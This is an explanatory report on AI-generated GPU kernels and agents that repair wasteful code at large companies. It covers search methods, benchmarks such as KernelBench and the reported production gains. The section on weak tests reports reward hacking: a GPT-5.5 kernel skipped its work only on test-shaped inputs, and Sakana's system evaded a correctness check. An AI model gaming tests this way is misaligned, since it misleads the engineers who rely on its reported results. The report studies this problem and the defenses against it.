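PyTorch is the framework in which Meta's engineers write their models. A kernel that crashes or gives a wrong answer scores zero. The simplest search always continues from the best kernel so far, but this can lead to a dead end. KernelEvolve can also use Monte Carlo tree search, which in its usual form continues from the branch with the highest value of

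average score + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number to this branch, and c controls how much the search explores. The second term increases when the search neglects a branch, so the search may return to a kernel with an ordinary first score. Each attempt can use its parent's history, compare other versions from the same parent, or start without the history.

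*KernelEvolve* includes a test on simple PyTorch operations in which the first 10 steps were independent attempts and the next 40 used feedback. Feedback raised the speed of the best cosine kernel from 2.8 to 3.05 times that of the compiled PyTorch version, so most of the speedup came from the independent attempts.

A language model may also be better than a formula at deciding what to try next. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) compared two search methods. In one, a model read the archive of past kernels and chose each new direction, while the other was a tree search that used a similar formula. Given the same amount of time, the model-led search did better on 35 of 38 problems because it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts.

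KernelEvolve's knowledge base provides information that the language model didn't learn in training. This is essential for MTIA, because Meta keeps the chip's design private and public code contains almost no examples. The knowledge base has more than 100 documents, with 15 to 40 for each type of chip. They include general tuning advice, hardware manuals and rules that forbid shortcuts such as calling an existing library instead of writing a kernel. The system chooses which documents to add to the prompt based on the latest test. If a kernel is waiting for memory, for example, it adds material on how that chip's memory works.

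For MTIA, the documents explain how to look up common mathematical functions in a hardware table and how to pass data between neighboring processors. Without these documents, the models write GPU-style code that fails to compile or gives wrong answers. When a search succeeds, the system adds the useful techniques to the knowledge base, so the next engineer with a similar problem starts from a better kernel.

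The test harness runs every candidate and its PyTorch equivalent on the same inputs. Meta's April 2026 post describes this as a check for bitwise accuracy, but the paper describes a looser test that allows small differences depending on the number format. This makes sense for kernels because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. The harness also measures memory traffic, idle processors and the timing of individual instructions. The model can use these measurements to work out why a kernel is slow, which it couldn't do from the running time alone.

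Testing kernels takes up scarce hardware. One Meta server can run hundreds of programs that generate kernels, but it has only eight GPUs or 24 MTIA chips. In an earlier arrangement, each program would have held a chip for 8 to 12 minutes, mostly while waiting for the language model. Meta now generates code on ordinary processors and sends finished kernels to a shared pool of AI chips. It also prepares the testing software in advance, which cuts the setup for each test from at least 10 minutes to seconds.

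Finally, Meta trains smaller models on the records of these searches, which contain the code changes, reasoning and measurements behind each fast kernel. It uses reinforcement learning, with rewards based on each kernel's measured speed. Meta wants models that cost less to run and need fewer attempts. It reports that the smaller models keep the ability of much larger ones, but it gives no figures for the comparison.

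### Meta's production results

KernelEvolve increased the inference throughput of Andromeda, one of Meta's ads models, by more than 60% on Nvidia GPUs. Inference throughput is the amount of work a finished model completes per second. The baseline was already well optimized, using PyTorch's compiler and vendors' tuned libraries. On MTIA chips, training throughput for another ads model rose by more than 25%, but Meta doesn't specify the baseline for that result.

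These figures apply to whole models, so they are more informative than the paper's largest speedup, a factor of 17 for one normalization kernel on MTIA. A 60% rise in throughput means each request takes 37.5% less chip time. By Amdahl's law, the code that KernelEvolve improved must have accounted for at least 37.5% of Andromeda's running time. If the new kernels were 2.3 times as fast as the old ones, that share would have been about two-thirds. The code that Google's tiling heuristic improved accounted for much less, 5% of Gemini's training time.

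KernelEvolve helps serve trillions of requests a day, but Meta hasn't published an average gain across all its models, so the 60% figure may not apply to every request.

### Why new chips and unusual operations gain the most

The simplest operations often have little room for improvement. In the PyTorch test, KernelEvolve's kernels for division and for finding the largest value stayed about as fast as the compiled versions. Its addition kernel improved during the search but reached only 0.70 times the baseline speed. These simple operations spend most of their running time moving data. If the existing code already uses the memory at full speed, rewriting the kernel can't help much, although fusing it with another operation might.

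Large matrix multiplications require much more arithmetic, but chipmakers have spent years tuning them because almost every AI model uses them. Few companies would spend an expert's time on an operation that only one ads model needs. Suppose Meta wanted hand-tuned versions of 200 data-preparation operations on three types of chip. At two to eight weeks each, the 600 kernels would take one engineer 23 to 92 years, and new chips would arrive long before the work was done.

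Many unusual operations run on general-purpose code. KernelEvolve made three of Meta's data-preparation operations 4.1, 9.3 and 9.8 times as fast as their PyTorch versions. Much of that gain is probably due to how little work had gone into optimizing the PyTorch versions, but automated search makes it practical to improve kernels that engineers would otherwise never get to.

A convolution kernel from Meta's ads system shows how specialized the results can be. It scans a long record of a user's actions for patterns. *KernelEvolve* compares it with PyTorch's standard version and with a common trick that treats the record as a two-dimensional image in order to use a faster Nvidia library. The times below are in milliseconds on an H100, using 16-bit numbers.

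| Input | Standard PyTorch | Two-dimensional trick | KernelEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 records, 96 channels, length 200 (used in production) | 0.342 | 0.241 | 0.149 |
| 32 records, 256 channels, length 1,024 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 64 records, 768 channels, length 1,024 | 0.715 | 0.554 | 1.128 |

On the production input, the new kernel was 2.3 times as fast as standard PyTorch and 1.6 times as fast as the trick. The second comparison is fairer, because a competent engineer would already use the trick. On the largest input, the new kernel took twice as long as the trick. Meta had optimized it only for production shapes, so an operator would need to keep the old kernel for other inputs. AlphaEvolve instead searched for a heuristic that works across many shapes, which may partly explain its smaller gain.

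New chips offer similar opportunities because nobody has had time to tune their kernels. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) described the company's first chip for running models. On that chip, AI-written versions of selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks from an open model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by human experts, though OpenAI cautions that the figures don't apply to the full model. The chip had not yet entered service, so the experts' code was probably less refined than Nvidia's mature libraries.

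### What other AI companies report

The clearest figure for mature chips comes from OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models and made other kernel improvements, which together cut total serving costs by 20%. If cost is proportional to chip time, the same chips can produce 25% more output. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to write Triton and the related language Gluon, and built a tool, FpSan, to help check the results. OpenAI doesn't give the baseline for the 20% figure or explain how it separated the effect of kernels from its other efficiency work.

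GPT-5.6 Sol also improved speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This is faster than generating them one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's design, and the resulting changes raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. The gain comes mainly from running the large model fewer times for the same text, so it shouldn't count as a kernel speedup. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the 15% and 20% gains overlap, so multiplying them could overstate the total.

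Anthropic tests the same kind of skill by giving each new Claude model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

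The test shows that the models are improving rapidly, but production training can't speed up 52-fold in the same way. A training run that already uses 20% of its chips' peak speed could become at most five times as fast unless it did less arithmetic. The starting code would have to run at under 2% of peak speed to allow a 52-fold speedup with the same arithmetic on the same chip.

AI-written kernels also let companies start using new hardware sooner. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that Claude Mythos Preview had prepared one of its models to run on AMD's MI355X GPUs in about three days, work it estimated would once have taken 6 to 12 months. Claude wrote or converted almost all the kernels. But *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) reports that, according to a footnote, the three days covered only prompt processing, the stage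 before a model starts its reply, and only reached "a useful level of performance". Anthropic didn't disclose how the speed compared with that of Nvidia's chips.

The technology has still improved quickly. In August 2025, AMD tested its own kernel-writing agent, GEAK, on 30 kernels that experts had written. GEAK got 19 right, and those ran at an average of 0.92 times the speed of the experts' versions. By July 2026, an AMD executive was saying that some AI-written kernels were better than the most carefully hand-tuned ones. Nvidia's chief executive said in April that the company also uses AI on its kernels. If this makes Nvidia's standard libraries faster, every customer will benefit, but customers who search for faster kernels themselves will have less left to gain.

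As in the cooling trials, these companies measured their own systems, and some were promoting chips, models or a share offering at the time. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research favor successes and are hard to generalize from.

More AI agents won't necessarily find faster kernels if there aren't enough chips to test the kernels on. Dumoulin ran more than a thousand agents at once and found that progress depended on the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents. One fix to the way the system restarted increased that rate by a factor of 3.6. At AMD, a shortage of GPUs for testing code has held back software development, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as cited by Tom's Hardware.

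The computing needed for testing is easiest to justify for widely used kernels. Suppose a search occupies 100 accelerators for a week and makes a workload 1% more efficient. If the workload runs on 10,000 accelerators, the improvement frees the equivalent of 100 of them, which makes up for the computing used in the search in about a week. If the workload runs on only 100, this takes almost two years, and by then the next generation of chips may need a different kernel.

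## Do AI-written chip programs hold up outside benchmarks?

Google, Meta and OpenAI measured the gains from AI-written kernels in their own systems, mostly with tools that outsiders can't test. Other researchers have given publicly available models similar work. The resulting kernels range from some that beat experts' code to some that skip the calculation they were meant to perform.

### What a KernelBench score means

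Most of this research builds on a set of 250 tasks that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) published as *KernelBench*. Each task gives a model some PyTorch code and asks for a faster kernel that produces the same answers. A hundred tasks involve a single operation, another hundred chain several together, and the other 50 are whole AI models. The main score is

fast_p = tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch ÷ all tasks

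The score counts every correct kernel, however slow, when p is 0, and only those that run faster than PyTorch when p is 1. Early models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average.

Meta's KernelEvolve passed all 250 tasks. Every kernel therefore gave acceptable answers, but the pass rate doesn't measure how fast they ran. In *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash solved 99% of the chained tasks, but its correct kernels averaged only 0.65 times PyTorch's speed.

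A generated kernel can beat PyTorch on KernelBench and still be slower than expert code, because the benchmark runs PyTorch one operation at a time, without fusing any of them. It also leaves off TF32, a setting that lets recent Nvidia GPUs process 32-bit numbers on their fast matrix units with slightly less precision. Engineers can turn it on with one line of code. A generated kernel that did little more than call Nvidia's standard library with TF32 on could therefore look like a large improvement.

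When Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for PyTorch and tested correctness more strictly, the average speed of GPT-5.5's programs fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. None of the seven models they tested wrote programs that were faster than PyTorch on average at any of the three difficulty levels.

That result has limits too, since each model had five independent attempts at a task and no chance to learn from test results. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. Its programs averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on chained tasks with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the matrix units by default.

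### How searches exploit weak tests

One of GPT-5.5's kernels appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch because it skipped the calculation during the test. It was supposed to replace the negative numbers in a matrix with zero, but KernelBench's test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so returning them unchanged gave the correct result. The kernel did this only when the input had the shape used in the test. It did the real calculation for any other shape, so testing it on new shapes would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues found it by keeping the shape and changing the values, including reversing their signs.

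A search makes this problem worse because it keeps the highest-scoring kernels, and a kernel that skips the work will outscore any that does it. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a search system called the AI CUDA Engineer, named after Nvidia's programming platform. Outside programmers soon found that some of its speedups were false. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the test code to avoid the correctness check.

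Sakana's public archive contains about 30,000 kernels. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared their kernels with it in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. They first reviewed the fastest Sakana kernel for each problem. If it gamed the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

Sakana's researchers released a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in September 2025. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) first ran a new version of their search on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but fell to 1.49 times when they removed the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. In some tasks, the outputs were so small that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer.

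Robust-kbench varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust a model's parameters. On it, Sakana's system wrote kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's for the forward pass, with smaller gains for the backward pass. Language models screened the kernels before they were tested on a GPU, with 73 to 82% accuracy depending on the type of error. That is accurate enough to save testing time but not to approve a kernel for use.

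### Kernels from a working fleet

Even a benchmark that scores programs accurately can test the wrong operations. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Atrex-Bench from records of Alibaba's own AI services, collected on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. They selected 30 operations and 440 input shapes, and weighted each operation by its share of GPU time. One form of attention has 36% of the weight, and the top five operations together have 64%.

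The benchmark compares each kernel with a hardware limit:

shortest possible time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

score = shortest possible time ÷ kernel's actual time

The team calculates the operations and bytes from a reference version of the code, so an agent can't improve its score by changing the estimate. Agents also can't see the limit or the name of the deployed kernel.

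Six coding agents wrote kernels for an unnamed non-Nvidia accelerator. They had to use FlyDSL, a programming language that barely appears in the models' training data.

| Model | Correct | GPU time spent in FlyDSL code | Weighted share of hardware limit | Speed relative to deployed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 5.9% | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 10.7% | 0.85 |
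| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 43.8% | 4.7% | 0.19 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 40.1% | 4.3% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 0.12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 38.6% | 1.5% | 0.33 |

The best score was 10.7% of the hardware limit, and no agent matched Alibaba's deployed kernels on the median operation. The deployed kernels don't reach the limit either, and one reached only about 36% of it on one attention shape, so the 10.7% score doesn't mean that Alibaba's kernels were nine times as fast.

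The last column of the table compares AI-written kernels with deployed ones more directly, but it weights every operation equally and leaves out incorrect kernels. Opus 4.7's kernels almost matched the deployed ones by this measure, even though they reached only about 1% of the hardware limit on the most heavily used attention operation.

The agents did much better on operations limited by memory than on those limited by arithmetic. Opus 4.7's median score was 20.7% of the limit on memory-limited operations and 0.9% on arithmetic-limited ones. GPT-5.5 reached 7.4% on the arithmetic-limited operations, which explains most of its lead in the weighted score. A fast kernel for these operations needs well-chosen tiles and must load new data while the matrix units work on the old.

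The weaker models also got many of their correct answers by calling PyTorch or the chipmaker's existing kernels instead of writing new ones. This can be a sensible engineering choice, but it doesn't make an operation run faster than it would with the software a data center already has.

Yang and colleagues then built their own optimization agent, AKA. It measures a kernel, finds what is slowing it down, looks up advice, makes one kind of change and tests the result. Its library contains 298 reference kernels and 244 tuning documents. When it gets stuck, it hides some of its notes on past attempts and starts again from the best kernel so far.

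With AKA, both Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max wrote kernels that beat the deployed ones by 6 to 31% on all three operations tested. In the clearest case, Qwen3.7-Max without AKA produced a version that only called PyTorch and took about 2.8 milliseconds. Its version with AKA took 79 microseconds, compared with about 95 for the deployed kernel. The agent started from an existing FlyDSL kernel for the same operation, so the gain came partly from access to expert code.

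The test used only one shape per operation and one timed run per kernel. The three operations have a combined weight of 5.5%, so even if Opus 4.7's improvements held for every shape, they would save about 1% of the GPU time that the 30 operations use.

### From simple baselines to expert code

Results on two other benchmarks look very different, largely because their baselines differ. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (Han, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) introduced MSKernelBench, which has 50 tasks, each in 16-bit and 32-bit versions. The tasks include scientific computing and work with sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. Each kernel must work on several input sizes, and larger inputs count more toward its speed score.

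The researchers' system, CUDAMaster, splits the work among agents that plan, write, compile and debug. Using OpenAI's small o4-mini model, it solved every task correctly, beat the baseline on 94% and more than doubled its speed on 60%, at an average cost of 27 cents per task. But the baselines were deliberately simple, unoptimized programs. For six operations, the team also compared CUDAMaster's programs with expert-tuned code or the output of another AI system. On two of them, a convolution and a dot product, its programs were up to 1.8 times as fast as Nvidia's libraries. These results are impressive for a cheap model, but six chosen operations are not enough to show how often it beats experts.

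*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) set a much harder standard. It uses 26 tasks for which experts had found a clever way to reduce the work. For example, one training method repeatedly updates a large rectangular matrix. The expert version combines several updates using smaller square matrices and applies them to the large matrix only twice.

Five models worked on each task for up to 350 turns. A turn is one round of using tools and reading the results. In a second run, the models also received a written explanation of the expert's design, but not the expert's code. The final kernels had to work on all 85 combinations of task and input settings. In the table, the experts' average speed is set to 1.

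| Model | Speed without guidance | Speed with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

GPT-6-Astra, the newest model in these comparisons, was the only one to beat the experts without guidance, by 15%. The scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 include a penalty for tasks they failed. The expert kernels were about 42 times as fast as the PyTorch reference, so a kernel half as fast as the experts' would still run at about 21 times PyTorch's speed and look very good if PyTorch were the only baseline.

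The comparison may slightly favor the models because they could tune their code for the exact shapes in the test, while each expert implementation had to handle all the settings for its task.

Guidance helped every model, which suggests that missing knowledge explains part of the gap. It raised Opus 4.8's estimated cost for all 26 tasks from $632 to $820, but the extra $188 is small if the kernel will run on thousands of chips.

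Another team reached a similar conclusion in *KLINEAGE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Their system takes expert kernels apart one optimization at a time and records when each one works. For instance, loading several numbers at once works only if they are properly aligned in memory. On five new operations, an agent with these notes wrote kernels that ran 1.73 times as fast on an H100 as those from an agent given only the expert source code.

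### What happens inside a whole model

A kernel can be correct and fast by itself and still fail when an operator installs it. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took operations from 47 AI model designs and compared new kernels with those in production software such as vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. It tested five agents for a total of about 6,900 hours.

Four of the agents, using Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or both, wrote kernels that averaged 1.6 to 6.6 times the speed of the production versions when tested in isolation. The researchers then put each agent's winning kernels into 11 complete models. Only 22 of 110 attempts ran correctly without changes. Some kernels conflicted with the compiler, and others crashed on input shapes that the isolated tests hadn't included. One set of kernels passed every individual check but made an image model produce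 only textures.

After the researchers removed the faulty kernels, the best agent's average speedup was 1.25 times. An object-detection model ran up to 2.2 times as fast, but language-model serving stayed within 6% of the original speed. For comparison, ordinary vLLM updates over about four months raised the median model's throughput by 7% on the same type of GPU.

Careful checking also affected the ranking of the agents. KDA, which adds planning and a second model's review to Claude, produced a working set of kernels for all 11 models. Claude Code, which used the same Claude model without those steps, did so for only six, although its kernels were at least as fast when tested in isolation.

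Production teams need several kinds of checks because of failures like these. Google tested its Gemini kernel on input shapes held out from tuning, which shows whether a speedup carries over. But testing with new input values, which exposed GPT-5.5's trick, is better at catching wrong answers.

Teams must also decide how much numerical error to allow. A loose tolerance can pass a wrong kernel, while a tight one can reject a good kernel over harmless rounding. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes tightening KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 and increasing the number of timed runs from 10 to 128. Oliaro and colleagues instead based their tolerance for most models on how much the production software's answers varied between two runs.

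A team should then time the whole model on real requests, since a faster kernel can slow down the code around it. Human review is still useful after these tests. Google used human review for AlphaEvolve's attention code, and Li and colleagues combined it with automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues had two language models inspect 453 kernels that had passed their stricter tests and run faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six kernels, and human reviewers found that four of these were cheating and two were legitimate.

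### Why company results look better

GPT-5.6 Sol's rewritten kernels contributed to OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs, but on D2K-Bench without guidance, the model reached only 56% of the speed of the experts' code. In the FastKernels test, its kernels made complete models 4% slower on average when it wrote each kernel separately, and 10% faster when it built larger kernels on top of its own smaller ones.

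Differences in tools and time might explain this, but differences in the base model can't. OpenAI's engineers could give the model their own code, measurements and checking tool, and Meta's search could draw on private chip documents. Google's search ran for days, whereas in the FastKernels test, GPT-5.6 Sol spent a median of under two hours on each operation when it wrote the kernels separately. AKA's results also suggest that a good library and repeated measurement can turn a poor kernel into a competitive one.

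The choice of tasks also affects the results. Meta gained most on operations that few engineers had tuned, and the largest whole-model gains in FastKernels were outside mainstream language-model serving. D2K-Bench, by contrast, uses operations chosen because experts had already done well on them.

Companies also choose which results to use and publish. A benchmark average includes the slow kernels, but an operator can keep its old kernel whenever the new one is slower. GPT-5.5's kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, but using only the faster half would have saved time. Deployed gains can therefore be real even if most attempts fail, but another operator can't use them to predict what a typical attempt will achieve.

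The newest result narrows the gap between the two sets of evidence. Most of the weak results come from models older than GPT-6-Astra, which can beat expert kernels without a company's private tools. But D2K-Bench times kernels on their own, and FastKernels didn't test GPT-6-Astra inside complete models. If kernels that took up half of a model's running time became 15% faster, the whole model would run in 6.5% less time, provided the new kernels worked with the rest of the software.

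## Can AI agents find and repair wasteful code across a whole company?

Chip kernels are a small part of the code at a large internet company. Most of the rest runs on ordinary processors, where it serves web pages, searches databases and chooses ads. Engineers change this code thousands of times a day. Meta and Google now use language models to find and fix the parts that waste processor time.

### How small slowdowns add up

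Adding a feature can make a program slightly slower, which engineers call a performance regression. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports about 800 regressions a year on one Meta platform, which runs code on more than half a million servers. The median regression raised processor use by 0.048%, equivalent to about 240 servers. About a tenth raised it by only 0.005 to 0.01%, but together these would have wasted around 4,000 servers.

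Eight hundred regressions of the median size would add 38% to the platform's processor use in a year, and some regressions are much larger. Yoon and colleagues estimate that the regressions Meta catches on this platform each year would otherwise waste more than half a million servers, about as many as the platform uses.

Developers still have to fix the performance regressions that software detects. In one month, Meta's detection software reported 217 regressions on the platform, and developers did nothing about 24 of them. The platform had four serious performance incidents in 2023, including two that the software had detected but developers didn't act on in time. Meta describes engineers' time as the bottleneck, because they are also expected to build new products. Developers often either withdrew the change that caused a regression, which delayed their work, or left it in place, which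 wasted server capacity.

### Detecting a slowdown of 0.005%

A server's processor use fluctuates by far more than 0.005%, so Meta's detection software, FBDetect, measures individual subroutines, the small named parts of a program. It regularly records which subroutines each server is running. A subroutine that appears in 8 of 100 samples accounts for about 8% of the processor time. A regression that adds 0.005% to a whole service's processor use is much easier to detect in a subroutine that uses 0.1% of the processor time, because it increases that subroutine's use by 5% (0.005 ÷ 0.1).

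The statistics follow a simple rule:

smallest detectable change ∝ √(variance of the samples ÷ number of samples)

Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many samples. FBDetect measures subroutines and uses some other techniques to lower the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000, so it can collect enough samples in hours or days instead of weeks or years.

Most apparent regressions are false alarms. In one month FBDetect's first test flagged 3.96 million changes on the platform, nearly all of them temporary effects of server failures, maintenance or bursts of traffic. Others appeared when engineers moved code from one subroutine to another, which made the second look slower although the total hadn't changed. Filters reduced these changes to the 217 reports. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of the reports and judged 21 of those false alarms.

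FBDetect then looks for the cause among changes that went live just before the regression. It checks which subroutines each change affects and compares the change's description with the regression. It suggested causes for 75 of the 217 reports. Developers confirmed 71 of those and found the causes of only six more reports by hand. Some regressions have no single cause, often because a new feature was expected to use more processor time. An agent can't repair a regression of that kind without removing part of the feature.

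### How Meta's agents write a fix

The steps so far all use conventional statistics and code analysis. Meta has added language-model agents to do the work that used to follow these steps. The agents have tools for searching code or looking up measurements, and "skills", which are written instructions based on what experienced engineers do.

When FBDetect traces a regression to a code change, an agent called the AI Regression Solver looks up the subroutines that slowed down and the lines that changed. It then applies the skill for that type of problem. If a change made a program log too many events, for example, the skill's advice is to log only a sample of them. The agent writes a fix and sends it for review to the person who made the original change.

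Meta uses the same tools to speed up code that has always been slow. An engineer chooses from a list of proposed improvements, such as storing a function's result so the program doesn't recalculate it. The agent reads the proposal, the documentation, examples of similar fixes and the files involved. It writes the new code, checks the syntax and style, and confirms that the code addresses the right problem. The engineer can then apply the new code in their editor with one click.

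Meta reports that automated diagnosis can cut about ten hours of investigation to about 30 minutes. The company doesn't say how many cases this is based on or whether ten hours is typical, and the figure excludes the time to review and release a fix. But even a much smaller reduction would let engineers deal with more regressions.

### How many of the megawatts are due to AI?

Meta also reports that its Capacity Efficiency program has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power. That is a large amount even for Meta, whose new AI cluster *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes as "gigawatt-scale". But the figure covers the whole program, which is years older than the agents. Meta says that the AI systems contribute, but not how much. It also doesn't give a baseline or the period over which the program recovered the power.

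The older systems could account for hundreds of megawatts by themselves. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers both FBDetect and ServiceLab, which tests code before release. Both had been in use for over seven years, and each year they detect regressions that could otherwise waste millions of standard machines. On one platform, FBDetect catches regressions each year that could waste half a million servers, which comes to 200 MW if each server draws 400 watts.

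Faster diagnosis alone adds little to the savings. Fixing a median regression nine and a half hours sooner frees 240 servers for that time, about 0.1% of what the regression would waste in a year if left unfixed. The agents save much more when they fix problems that people would have ignored. If the 24 neglected reports described real regressions of average size, fixing them all would have increased that month's savings on the platform by about 12%. The proactive improvements could add more, since engineers might never have had time to make them, but Meta has published no separate figures for them.

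Meta could measure the agents' contribution by randomly assigning some regressions to them and leaving the rest to the usual process. It could then compare how many regressions developers fixed in each group, how quickly they fixed them, and how much power the fixes saved.

AI may also be creating some of the waste. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes figures from Meta's internal systems that Reuters obtained. They show that changes to the company's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or better features rose only 36% and major technical and security incidents rose 40%. These figures don't measure slowdowns, but if each change is as likely as before to cause one, 220% more changes would cause 3.2 times as many slowdowns.

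Correct code can still be slow. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared the speed of correct bug fixes by four leading models and human developers in 262 cases. The models that fixed the most bugs tended to write the slower fixes, so the ranking by speed was nearly the reverse of the ranking by bugs fixed. But the differences in speed exceeded measurement noise in at most 42% of cases, so many of the fixes ran at about the same speed.

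### Google's ECO

AI's contribution is easier to isolate at Google, where a system called ECO writes the edits itself and the company tracks each one. *ECO* (2025), which Lin, Maas and colleagues revised for a conference in July 2026, describes how the system works.

ECO starts with mistakes that engineers have fixed before. The team collected more than 55,000 past edits that had made Google's code faster, then sorted them by type. In one common mistake, a program copies an entire record just to read part of it. Changing a few characters lets the program read the original. In another, a program adds items to a list without reserving space for them, so it has to move the whole list to a larger area of memory each time the list runs out of room. If the space doubles each time, the list moves ten times on its way to 1,000 items. One line of code that reserves the space in advance can avoid all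 ten moves.

ECO then searches billions of lines of code for similar mistakes. Google's measuring software picks out functions that use between 0.1% and 25% of a program's processor time, which leaves more than 10 million candidates. ECO converts each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar functions have similar numbers. For each known mistake, it retrieves the 500 closest matches and ranks them by how much their text, data types, loops and branches resemble the example.

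A language model then edits the code. ECO runs every test the edit could affect and has the model check its own work against a list of common errors. An engineer responsible for the code then decides whether to accept the edit. After release, Google monitors the program's processor use and can undo the edit.

ECO has made over 6,400 edits to Google's production code, changing more than 25,000 lines, and Google had to undo fewer than 0.5% of them. That rate covers only the edits that had passed every check. Many others failed earlier, as the results for three types of fix show:

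| Type of fix | Went into production | Failed automated checks | Rejected by a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid copying a record | 47% | 16% | 36% |
| Avoid repeated lookups in a table | 15% | 37% | 47% |
| Reserve space for a list | 57% | 20% | 23% |

Table lookups were the hardest because the model had to reorganize more code and follow subtle C++ rules. Reviewers also made mistakes. One replaced a correct edit by ECO with their own version, which raised processor use so much that Google had to undo the change.

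Lin and colleagues put the total savings at several hundred thousand "normalized cores", a unit equal to the processing speed of one core on a reference machine. The paper's first version, *ECO* (2025), gave a higher figure of over 500,000 per quarter. A table in the revised version lists more than a million for the three types of fix above. These numbers are hard to reconcile, so the lowest is the safest to use.

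If each normalized core needs about 5 watts of server power, 500,000 of them would use 2.5 MW. Google's data centers drew an average of about 4,800 MW in 2025, so the saving would be around 0.05% of that. The saving could be several times larger and still be a small share of the total.

ECO is nevertheless cheap to run. Lin and colleagues estimate that generating 10,000 edits costs $3,000 in model use, not counting the engineers who built ECO and review its work. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, using 2.5 MW of electricity continuously costs about $1.5 million a year.

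Google also uses Clang-Tidy, a tool that searches for known mistakes using fixed rules. Lin and colleagues compared it with ECO on six versions of code that fails to reserve space for a list. Clang-Tidy could reliably fix only the simplest version, while ECO fixed all six. Lin and colleagues argue that writing enough rules to cover every variation would take more work than the savings justify.

On three small test programs, ECO's model sped up the code much less than experts did. Experts made the programs 3.6, 1.2 and 1.8 times as fast. With the best prompting method for each program, the model's median edit made them 1.01, 1.06 and 1.22 times as fast. Some of its edits made the code take at least 20 times as long to run. ECO is still useful to Google because it can examine far more code than experts have time for. However, the easy fixes are running out, and Lin and colleagues report that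 the remaining ones are more complex and produce more false leads.

### Agents that start without a profile or a known pattern

Agents get less help in public benchmarks and perform worse. In *SWE-fficiency* (2025), agents tried to speed up real open-source projects, and none achieved more than about 0.23 times the speedup that human experts did. They often broke existing tests or worked on the wrong function. On simpler tasks, they could match the experts.

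*SWE-Opt* (2026) gave models a single attempt at each task. Most of the edits that kept the code correct had no effect on speed distinguishable from noise, and some made the code slower. The human solutions sped up most tasks about 15-fold.

Meta and Google avoid part of this problem by using measurements to choose where the agent looks. Measuring the results also helps. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an agent's success rate on 81 performance bugs rose from 3% to 20% when it timed its fixes. A company without good measurements shouldn't expect results like ECO's, although newer models may need less help.

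### Databases, caches and compilers

Google has also used AlphaEvolve, the program-search system that improved Borg's placement rule, on software that many of its services share. One example is Spanner, a large Google database. Spanner writes new data to small sorted files and later merges them into larger ones, so it writes the same data several times. Engineers measure this as

write amplification = data written to storage ÷ data in the original request

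Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's rules for merging the files cut write amplification by 20%. If Spanner previously wrote 10 terabytes to store one terabyte of data, it would now write 8. The drives should therefore wear out more slowly, but they hold the same amount of data.

AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what to delete from a cache. The search took two days, compared with months of work by engineers, but Novikov and colleagues don't say how much better the rules are.

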